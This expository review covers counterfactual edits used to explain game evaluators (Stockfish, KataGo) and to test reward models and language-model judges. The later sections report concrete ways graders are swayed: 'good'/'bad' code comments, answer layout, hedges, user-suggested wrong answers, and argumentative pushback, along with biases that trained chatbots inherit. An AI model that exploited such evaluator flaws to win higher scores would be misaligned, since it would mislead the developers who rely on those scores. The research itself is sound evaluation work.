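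Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied Shapley values to chess engines. He first converts a centipawn score s into White's winning chance,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 s)),

so that an advantage of 100 centipawns becomes 59% and one of 1,000 becomes 97.5%. Every piece except the kings is removable. Engines cannot evaluate a board without a king, so the kings always stay and receive no value, even in a position where the best move is a king move.

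Removing other pieces can also make a board illegal, for instance by leaving a king in check on the opponent's turn. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side. If the board is still illegal, as when both kings are in check, he sets the score to 0.5.

Both repairs can distort the result. An extra turn may matter more than the missing piece, and the default score can credit a piece with an effect it does not have. For example, if White's chance is 0.95 with the piece and the board without it is illegal, the piece gets 0.45 for that comparison. Spinnato doesn't report how many boards needed either repair.

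In his first example, White has rooks on e4 and e3, Black has a queen on c6, and the position is level. He gives the score for all eight combinations.

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 50.0% |
| Rook on e4 and the queen | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3 and the queen | 28.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
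| None | 50.0% |

With three pieces, the weights are one third when none or both of the others are present, and one sixth when only one is. The rook on e4 gets

(0.983 − 0.500)/3 + (0.997 − 0.980)/6 + (0.277 − 0.017)/6 + (0.500 − 0.283)/3 = 0.28.

The other rook also gets 0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the three values sum to zero, as they should in a level position. Removing one piece at a time gives similar values in this case, 0.22 for each rook and −0.50 for the queen.

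The number of combinations of pieces doubles with every extra piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes around five minutes to analyze. At most 10,000 boards are evaluated per position. Stockfish 17.1 gets up to five seconds for the original position but only a tenth of a second for each edited one, so differences between them can reflect both the missing piece and the much shorter search. Equal time limits would remove this problem.

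Some of the results make good chess sense. In one position, a white pawn on f4 has a value of −0.16, which means it helps Black. White could give checkmate on several of the edited boards if the pawn were not in the way.

Spinnato also compares pieces of opposite colours. The table gives each piece's contribution to its own side.

| Position | White's winning chance | White's piece | Black's piece |
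|---|---|---|---|
| Black's rook is hemmed in | 97.5% | Rook, 0.56 | Rook, 0.32 |
| Open endgame | 81.1% | Bishop, 0.36 | Knight, 0.26 |
| White's bishop is blocked by pawns | 11.3% | Bishop, 0.27 | Knight, 0.40 |

He attributes the differences mainly to how freely the pieces can move. However, the values of all the pieces must add up to White's winning chance minus 0.5, so the winning side's pieces get more in total. In all three positions, the higher value belongs to the winning side's piece, so the differences may partly reflect who is winning. A fairer test would compare the same rook in two positions with equal overall scores, trapped in one and free in the other.

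The same problem affects Spinnato's comparison of two engines on one position. Stockfish values a white rook at 0.41 and the black queen at 0.30, while Leela Chess Zero gives both about 0.35. But Stockfish puts White's winning chance at 90.6% and Leela puts it at 67.1%, so their piece values must differ somewhere even if the pieces have the same relative importance in both engines.

### Piece values from twelve million removals

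*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) measures a piece's value by removing that piece alone and recording how the evaluation changes. This is fast because each piece needs only one extra evaluation. Tang and colleagues used Stockfish 17 at depth 20 to calculate over 12 million piece values from grandmaster games played in 2023. They say they adopt Spinnato's definition of a piece's value, but he uses Shapley values, which are meant to improve on single removal, and he warns that his values do not equal the change from removing a piece.

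They then trained a network to predict these values without running Stockfish. A network that received only the piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 78 centipawns on average. Adding the positions of all the other pieces lowered the error to 65. A piece's value therefore depends on the pieces around it, although the network still missed much of this effect. Its input also omitted whose turn it was.

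To compare their results with traditional piece values, they divided the median for each type of piece by the median for a pawn. They used grandmaster Larry Kaufman's values as a reference.

| Piece | Kaufman | Single removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| Bishop | 3.5 | 3.54 |
| Rook | 5 | 3.77 |
| Queen | 9.75 | 5.14 |

The measured values of rooks and queens are much too low. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish has tied its scores to winning chances since version 15.1. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose the game, so losing more material makes less difference. Repeating the removals with a version older than 15.1 would test this explanation.

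Removing one piece at a time could also produce the low values by itself. If a player's rooks can do some of what the missing queen did, the method undervalues the queen, just as it undervalued the two rooks. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores such interactions. Computing Shapley values for a sample of the same positions would show how much of the gap this explains.

The method skips pieces whose removal makes the board illegal. This and some computing problems leave out only about 1% of the values, but the missing pieces are not a random sample, because pieces that shield a king from check are often among the most important on the board. In a game from the 2023 world championship, Ding Liren moved a rook to g6, where it shielded his king from an attack along the diagonal. Without the rook, his king would be in check on White's turn, which is illegal, so the method cannot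 value the rook.

### Random stones and strategic tension

In Go, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, from October 2026, uses added stones to measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. The calculation has five steps:

1. KataGo searches the position with 100 visits and estimates who will own each point.
2. A program lists the groups of stones and the *contested zones*, areas of empty points whose ownership is still uncertain.
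3. The program adds a stone for the player to move on a random empty point, and KataGo estimates ownership again with 10 visits. It does this for five stones, returning to the original board each time.
4. For each group or zone i, it records the shift Δᵢ, the change in average ownership. For a group, the average covers its liberties.
5. For each pair i and j, it averages the product ΔᵢΔⱼ over the added stones and ignores the sign of the result.

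Suppose one added stone shifts two groups by 0.2 each, and another shifts them by 0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying the two shifts for each stone gives 0.04 and −0.04, which average to zero, so the groups show no consistent connection. If each stone had shifted both groups by 0.2 in the same direction, the average would have been 0.04.

The strength of the link between i and j is

w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19.

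The first factor weakens links between distant parts of the board. Here d is the distance between i and j, and L shrinks as the board fills up. For two groups, E is 1 divided by the number of liberties, so groups close to capture have stronger links. The link between a group and a zone grows with the group's liberties and the zone's size. Zones have no direct links to each other.

*Strategic tension* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these links. It equals w for two groups joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three groups all linked to each other at that strength. It therefore rises when many parts of the board are connected at once.

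By this measure, tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, with a marked increase after AlphaGo's success in 2016. Among amateurs, tension falls as players become stronger. Random moves produce more tension than professional play for most of a game, so a high value may come from skilful coordination or chaos.

The researchers tested the measure on 200 games that KataGo played against itself, taking a reading every ten moves.

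| What they varied | Settings | Effect on average tension |
|---|---|---|
| Number of added stones | 1, 5, 20 or 100 | Within about 0.2 of the result for 100 stones, a few percent of the peak |
| Visits before and after adding a stone | 20 and 2, 50 and 5, 100 and 10, or 200 and 20 | Slight deviations with the smallest search, and very little difference between the two largest |
| Choice of a single stone | Random, or KataGo's favourite move | Within about 0.3 |

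Their conclusion that the measure is robust holds for averages over many games, but these tests don't show how reliable the measure is for a single position.

The close agreement also raises doubt about what the measure captures. If stones in different places affect the groups in different ways, tension should be lower with a hundred stones than with one, because products with opposite signs cancel and a single stone gives only one product. Tension was nearly the same, so the shifts were probably similar wherever the stone went. One possible reason is that a random stone usually wastes a turn, which helps the opponent in several places at once. Another is that KataGo searches with only a tenth as many visits after the edit as before it.

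The test with KataGo's favourite move points to the second reason. That move does not waste a turn, and KataGo's first estimate already assumes good play, so ownership should change little. Yet the tension was almost the same as with a random stone. A useful control would be to evaluate the unedited board again with 10 visits and calculate the tension from those shifts. If the tension remained high, much of the measured tension would come from the smaller search. Comparing the four search settings does not test this, because all of them kept the same ten-to-one ratio.

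### When the edited board is too strange

An evaluator learns from positions that arise in play. A board with half its pieces missing may be an off-distribution input, and the score may change because the evaluator handles such boards badly, whether or not the missing piece mattered. If y is the true value of a position and e is the evaluator's error, so that f = y + e, then

f(x) − f(x∖i) = [y(x) − y(x∖i)] + [e(x) − e(x∖i)].

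The measurement cannot separate the piece's true value (the first bracket) from the change in the evaluator's error (the second).

An error that appears only on strange boards is weak evidence of how the evaluator treats a piece in ordinary games, even if the aim is to explain the evaluator, errors included.

This problem can be serious in medical imaging. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They call this *missingness bias* and report that its severity depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

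There is some evidence of the same problem in Go. Zhou and colleagues found that KataGo's score is usually skewed when one colour has far fewer stones than the other. They attribute this to its training, since both players have similar numbers of stones in real games. Part of the skew may be correct, though, because a player missing several stones is behind.

How much the objection matters depends on the method. It matters least for removing a single piece in chess, because a position with one pawn missing looks like an ordinary position in which someone has lost a pawn. It also matters fairly little for the tension study, because adding one stone for the player to move amounts to playing a random move. The study found that KataGo's ownership estimates broadly agreed with Leela Zero's in 50 positions, but none of those positions had added stones.

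Shapley values are much more exposed to this problem because the formula gives every size of S the same total weight, 1/n. With 14 removable pieces, only a fourteenth of a piece's Shapley value comes from comparing the real position with the one missing only that piece, while half comes from boards that are also missing most of the other pieces.

Endgame tables can partly address this problem in chess. They cover all eight boards in Spinnato's example, which have at most five pieces each, so they could show how far Stockfish's errors affect the values. Networks can also handle some strange boards well. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a chess transformer consistently chose legal moves in situations very different from its training and played good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. When the starting positions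 of the pieces were shuffled, it was weaker than programs that search. However, piece removal depends on accurate scores, and a network can choose good moves without scoring positions accurately.

Sridhar and colleagues list several remedies from image and text research, which transfer to board games with varying success:

- **Replace the missing part with something realistic.** In chess, one could move a bishop to a poor square instead of deleting it. This keeps the material the same, but it measures the value of the bishop's placement and not of having a bishop.
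- **Train the network on incomplete inputs, or change its design to handle them.** Either remedy produces a different evaluator, which may not use the pieces in the same way as the original.
- **Correct the outputs.** Sridhar and colleagues adjust a network's outputs so that its answer for an incomplete input matches its answer for the complete one. This makes sense when the missing parts are irrelevant. Removing a queen should change the score, so in chess the correction would also remove part of the effect that the experimenter wants to measure.

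### Making the contrast by legal play

Another response is to compare two positions reached by different moves instead of editing a board. Press and Golubev (2026) used this method in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* to test explanations of why an engine prefers one move to another. An explanation consists of *motifs*, yes-or-no features such as "the player to move has an extra pawn", which a short program can check on any board.

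Stockfish 18 plays on from each of 100 starting positions, once after the best move and once after a weaker one. Positions that keep an advantage of at least 75 centipawns are *positives*, and positions after the weaker move, where the advantage is gone, are *negatives*. A good motif should be present in the positives but not the negatives.

That contrast is too loose by itself because the two lines of play differ in many irrelevant ways. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the negatives but did not explain the advantage. Press and Golubev therefore add *nearby negatives*. They follow a good continuation almost to its end, then have the player with the advantage choose a weaker move, and Stockfish replies. The resulting position shares all but its last two moves with a position that keeps the advantage. Neither of those two moves is a capture or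 a promotion, so both boards have the same pieces. The pawn on d6 was still there in the nearby negative, which showed that the motif was irrelevant.

Each motif is tested on three sets of examples that the language model proposing it has not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. Its score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three sets. When eight language models proposed motifs directly, their average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Several motifs fitted all the examples the models had seen but scored zero because they were also true of every nearby negative. One of these required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. When the models instead chose from motifs they had already tested on 200,000 other positions, their averages rose to between 17.4% and 29.6%. Press and Golubev also applied the method to Go, using scores from KataGo.

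Legal play avoids illegal boards and missing pieces, and it gives each position a real move history, which the edited Go and chess positions in earlier experiments lacked. But the experimenter has less control over what changes. Two quiet moves can alter threats, defended squares and the freedom of several pieces, so a nearby negative seldom isolates one feature. Stockfish's scores also determine which positions count as negatives, so a motif that separates them from the positives correlates with those scores but need not cause them. Press and Golubev say they do not test whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning.

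This method also can't produce some contrasts. No pair of quiet moves removes a queen and leaves everything else in place, so measuring what the queen contributes still requires taking it off the board and checking how well the engine evaluates the resulting position.

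## Rewriting answers to test reward models and language-model judges

Few edits to a written answer change only one property. Shortening an answer usually drops some facts, and making it friendlier may also change its length or grammar. Chess positions are easier to edit because an experimenter can remove a queen and leave every other piece in place.

Two kinds of evaluator are in wide use. A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Most reward models are language models that engineers have trained further on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other scores r₂, the usual method treats

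1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

as the probability that people prefer the first answer, and adjusts the network to raise it. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly. They also use reward models for *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, a feature that the reward model wrongly favours is likely to become more common in the chatbot's answers.

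A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to decide whether a new version is an improvement.

### Why a single rewrite can mislead

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers is the simplest way to test whether a reward model favours long ones, but it mixes the effect of length with other differences, since the long answers may also be better informed or more carelessly typed. If a language model can rewrite each answer to change only its length, comparing the scores within each matched pair of original and rewrite avoids this problem.

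A language model asked to change one feature of a text may change others too, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to add or remove an opening vowel. One badly misspelled review began with "It" and received a score of −7.6 from a reward model. GPT-4o removed the "It" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel. But when GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the spelling accounted for the whole difference.

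### How the double rewrite works

Reber and colleagues turn this check into a method of measurement. Let w be 1 if an answer y has the attribute under test and 0 if it does not. Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of y without the attribute, Re(y, 1) is a rewrite with it, and R is the reward model's score. For an answer that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

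For an answer that starts without it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both formulas subtract the score of a version without the attribute from the score of a version with it. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so its tendency to correct spelling affects them equally. The estimated effect of the attribute is the average difference over all the answers.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of a long answer and subtracts 2 for typos. Suppose also that half the answers in a collection are long, and only the long ones have typos.

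| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with typos | 3.0 | 4.5 (short) | 5.0 (long) | 3.0 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 5.0 − 4.5 = +0.5 |
| Short, no typos | 4.5 | 5.0 (long) | 4.5 (short) | 5.0 − 4.5 = +0.5 | 5.0 − 4.5 = +0.5 |
| Average | | | | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Comparing the original scores directly gives −1.5, so the reward model seems to penalise length heavily. One rewrite reduces the error but still gives the wrong sign, and two rewrites recover the correct value.

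If the short answers had just as many typos, they would start at 2.5, and rewriting them once would give 5.0 − 2.5 = +2.5. The average of −1.5 and +2.5 is +0.5, which is correct. With equal numbers of long and short answers, a single rewrite therefore gives the wrong average only if the accidental change is more common in one group than in the other.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a set of reviews, adding typos to a growing share of the words in those reviews that began with a vowel. The true effect of the opening letter should be close to zero throughout. The direct comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates as the typos increased, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.

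They also measured the effect of length on a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, gradually changing the collection of reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one was short. The estimate from a single rewrite again stayed fairly close to zero, although it drifted downwards, while the estimate from the direct comparison was badly wrong.

### When the side effects do not cancel

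The method relies on two assumptions. The accidental changes must follow the same pattern whichever way GPT-4o rewrites, and they must add to the score independently of everything else. In symbols, let z stand for what the rewriter leaves alone and ξ for what it may change by accident. The score must have the form A(w, z) + B(ξ), and ξ must have the same distribution in both rewrites. The expected difference between the rewrites is then

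[A(1, z) + average of B] − [A(0, z) + average of B] = A(1, z) − A(0, z),

which is the effect of the attribute alone.

One published sample shows how comparing two rewrites can cancel out an unintended change. A user had mentioned a "task rabbit", and the original answer was an apology and a request for clarification. When asked to make this more positive, GPT-4o explained what the company Task Rabbit does. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but most of that rise could come from answering the question. The rewrite back to a negative tone kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an estimated tone effect of 0.014, whereas comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 0.031.

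In another sample, only the rewrite to a negative tone makes the answer false. The original answer lists what a degree in criminal justice is *able* to do. GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The rewrite back restored the meaning and scored 0.109. The double rewrite gives an effect of 0.070 for positive tone, but the reward model may have penalised the false statement rather than the tone. A second rewrite cannot remove this error, because the falsehood appears in only one of the two versions being compared.

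The additive form can fail as well. If a reward model favours length only in tidy prose, the double rewrite will show that preference even in a collection of untidy answers, because GPT-4o tidies both versions before the comparison. Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. The negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes asked about clothes that were "frustratingly square".

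The typo test is easy for the method because GPT-4o corrects spelling in both directions, which satisfies the assumption about direction almost by design. It doesn't show that the side effects of changing length or helpfulness cancel equally well. This matters for the most striking result on real reward models, that length had a much smaller effect when measured with the double rewrite than with the direct comparison. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be largely an artefact of poor measurement. Their figures support this for the way GPT-4o lengthens answers, which may differ from the way people write longer ones.

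### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

An experimenter can also reduce the problem of side effects by making the same edit to a good answer and a worse one, then checking whether the good one still scores higher, since an edit that makes both answers slightly uglier should not change which is better.

*reWordBench* (Zhaofeng Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on edited versions of RewardBench, a standard collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It applies up to 28 kinds of edit, depending on the subject. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web link. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

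The test covers ten of the highest-ranked models of December 2024. Seven return a score, and three are language-model judges that choose between two answers. The table shows how often three of the ten models ranked the better answer first, before and after some of the edits.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B (a judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random user handle | 92% → 90% | 89% → 88% | 93% → 93% |
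| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap the layout of the final answers in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| Add "bad" to the better program and "good" to the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

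The two edits to program comments do not affect what the programs do. Labelling both programs "bad" hardly changed the accuracy. This control edit shows that extra comments alone do not cause the failure. With opposite labels, Skywork-Reward did far worse than guessing, which shows that it relied on the labels in the comments.

In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every better answer had its result in a box and every worse answer had it under a heading, so a model could score well by recognising the box. Swapping the layouts lowered Skywork-Reward's score by 22 percentage points, so it probably relied partly on this shortcut, whereas InternLM2 apparently did not.

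The results for paraphrases are less certain because another language model, Llama-3-70B, wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample. A careless paraphrase can remove or even reverse a subtle difference between two answers, in which case the evaluator should change its ranking. The edits to comments and layout do not have this problem.

Accuracy can also hide changes, because an edit may correct some wrong rankings and spoil some right ones. One model, QRM, rose in accuracy from 71% to 83% when Wu and colleagues added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". At least 12% of its rankings must have changed, so the higher score still shows inconsistency. Counting the pairs that switch in either direction would measure consistency better.

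### Edits that should lower the score

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (FBI), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) put errors into good answers and checked whether judges gave the altered answers lower scores. The study is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all five judges it tested, including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B.

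GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then added errors to the answers, such as misspelling words, changing a date, ignoring a requested format or making a mistake in a calculation. Students checked every edited answer and kept an edit as an error only if it deserved a lower score. The final collection has 2,400 edited answers in 22 categories, and 516 of these answers have harmless edits that should not change the score.

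On average, the judges missed the errors in more than half the cases. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo changed its score when it graded answers one at a time, under each of two sets of instructions.

| Edit | Explain, then score | Explain, then score by a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Error in long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
| Factual error | 46% | 27% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 43% | 20% |
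| Reasoning error | 75% | 67% |
| Harmless edit | 29% | 4% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo graded better with the simpler instructions than with the rubric, because it missed fewer errors. But with the simpler instructions it also changed its score after 29% of the harmless edits, so many of the apparent detections may be reactions to editing in general. Subtracting the rate for harmless edits puts the rubric ahead in three of the four categories. For reasoning errors, the detection rate exceeds the rate for harmless edits by 63 percentage points with the rubric and 46 with the simpler instructions. The differences are 23 and 17 points for factual errors, and 16 and 14 for instruction-following errors. The simpler instructions remain ahead only for long-form writing, by 14 points to 11.

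This correction is rough because many of the harmless edits are paraphrases of the whole answer by another language model, while an error may change only one word. The rubric also allowed only scores from 1 to 3, so GPT-4-Turbo may have detected a spelling mistake without lowering the score by a full point. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

When the judges could compare each answer with the undamaged original, Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only 1% to 5% of the damaged answers, a better result than almost every other judge achieved. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits. It marked down most answers of both kinds, so its low scores for damaged answers are little evidence that it found the errors. The language models that rejected legal chess positions along with illegal ones had the same problem.

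### Newer reward models and judges

*reWordBench* and the FBI study each focus on a different type of error. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a software test suite for judges that covers both. It uses edits that reverse the correct verdict and changes to format, wording and length that should not affect it.

In *One Bias After Another*, the most detailed recent test of reward models, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one of which led the ranking on RewardBench's successor at the time. To test for length bias, they had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. They then checked whether each reward model still preferred the expanded answer to a wrong one of about 180 words.

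The oldest of the five, based on a network called DeBERTa, favoured the long answers. Several of the newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. That is plausible, but the experiment used a single rewrite by a fairly small language model, which may have added mistakes or clumsy phrases. Comparing the expanded answers with re-shortened versions of them would show how much of the penalty is for length.

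Their test of hedging avoids this difficulty because a template adds the same words to every answer. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge.

A third edit changes the prompt but not the answers. The experimenter adds a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's suggestion and checks whether the reward model now prefers it. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each model had answered correctly without the suggestion.

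| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 24% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 31% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 63% |

Judges based on current language models are also easy to sway. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 grading tasks. The models reversed their verdicts 25% to 71% of the time in response to scripted objections, and 62% to 91% of the time when another language model argued with them. The reversals almost always made the verdicts less accurate overall. These experiments changed the conversation around an answer rather than the answer itself, so they don't show which features of the answer the judge responds to.

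### What training on matched pairs has repaired

A developer who has pairs of equivalent answers can also train on them. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. If s is the human score for answer y to prompt x, and y′ is the paraphrase, training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))².

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards consistency. They set α to 10, then compared the retrained reward model with one trained in the ordinary way. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's result first and the retrained model's second.

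| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy on original answers | Accuracy after edits | Fall caused by paraphrases (points) | Fall caused by other edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% / 90.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 5.0 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 8.3 |
| Difficult conversation | 70.6% / 66.4% | 54.1% / 57.7% | 6.6 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 75.3% / 73.1% | 11.8 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 5.8 |
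| Code and mathematics | 86.6% / 84.9% | 65.9% / 69.1% | 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 16.6 |

The model trained only on paraphrases also became more resistant to typos, misleading comments and other edits absent from its training. On difficult conversations, it improved far more on these edits than on paraphrases. Retraining KataGo on contrasting ring positions had a narrower effect, since new kinds of ring still defeated it.

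The edits still reduced accuracy, but by less than before, and part of this improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original answers. For ordinary conversation, the total drop shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 because accuracy on the original answers fell and 4.3 because accuracy on the edited answers rose. In the safety part, accuracy on the edited answers fell, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. The consistency term may contribute to the lower accuracy, since a model can satisfy it by giving every answer nearly the same score.

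The retrained model was still more useful for choosing answers. In best-of-64 selection and related tests, its choices beat the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons. However, Llama-3-70B picked the winners, so this evidence depends on another language-model judge.

Fein and colleagues used matched pairs to change a reward model without retraining it. They recorded its activations for long and short correct answers to the same questions and calculated the average difference, scaled to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the activations for a new answer, they replace h with

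h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This greatly reduced the length bias in both the models that favoured long answers and those that penalised them. Average accuracy on RewardBench's successor barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses.

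Even when a corrected reward model no longer shows a bias in tests, the bias may reappear in another form in a chatbot trained against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They subtracted points for every hundred tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. The model learned to write shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained the model without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. They penalized length directly rather than training on matched pairs, but they argue that the same can happen whenever developers correct one bias at a time.

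They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or shifted to another feature. During training, the chatbot starts to write answers unlike those in the set, and the reward model's faults on these new answers are the ones that matter. They found that none of 30 published methods for reducing bias had been reported with the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train or select from at least two language models, then checking whether the answers have changed in length, confidence or agreement with the user, as well as in correctness.
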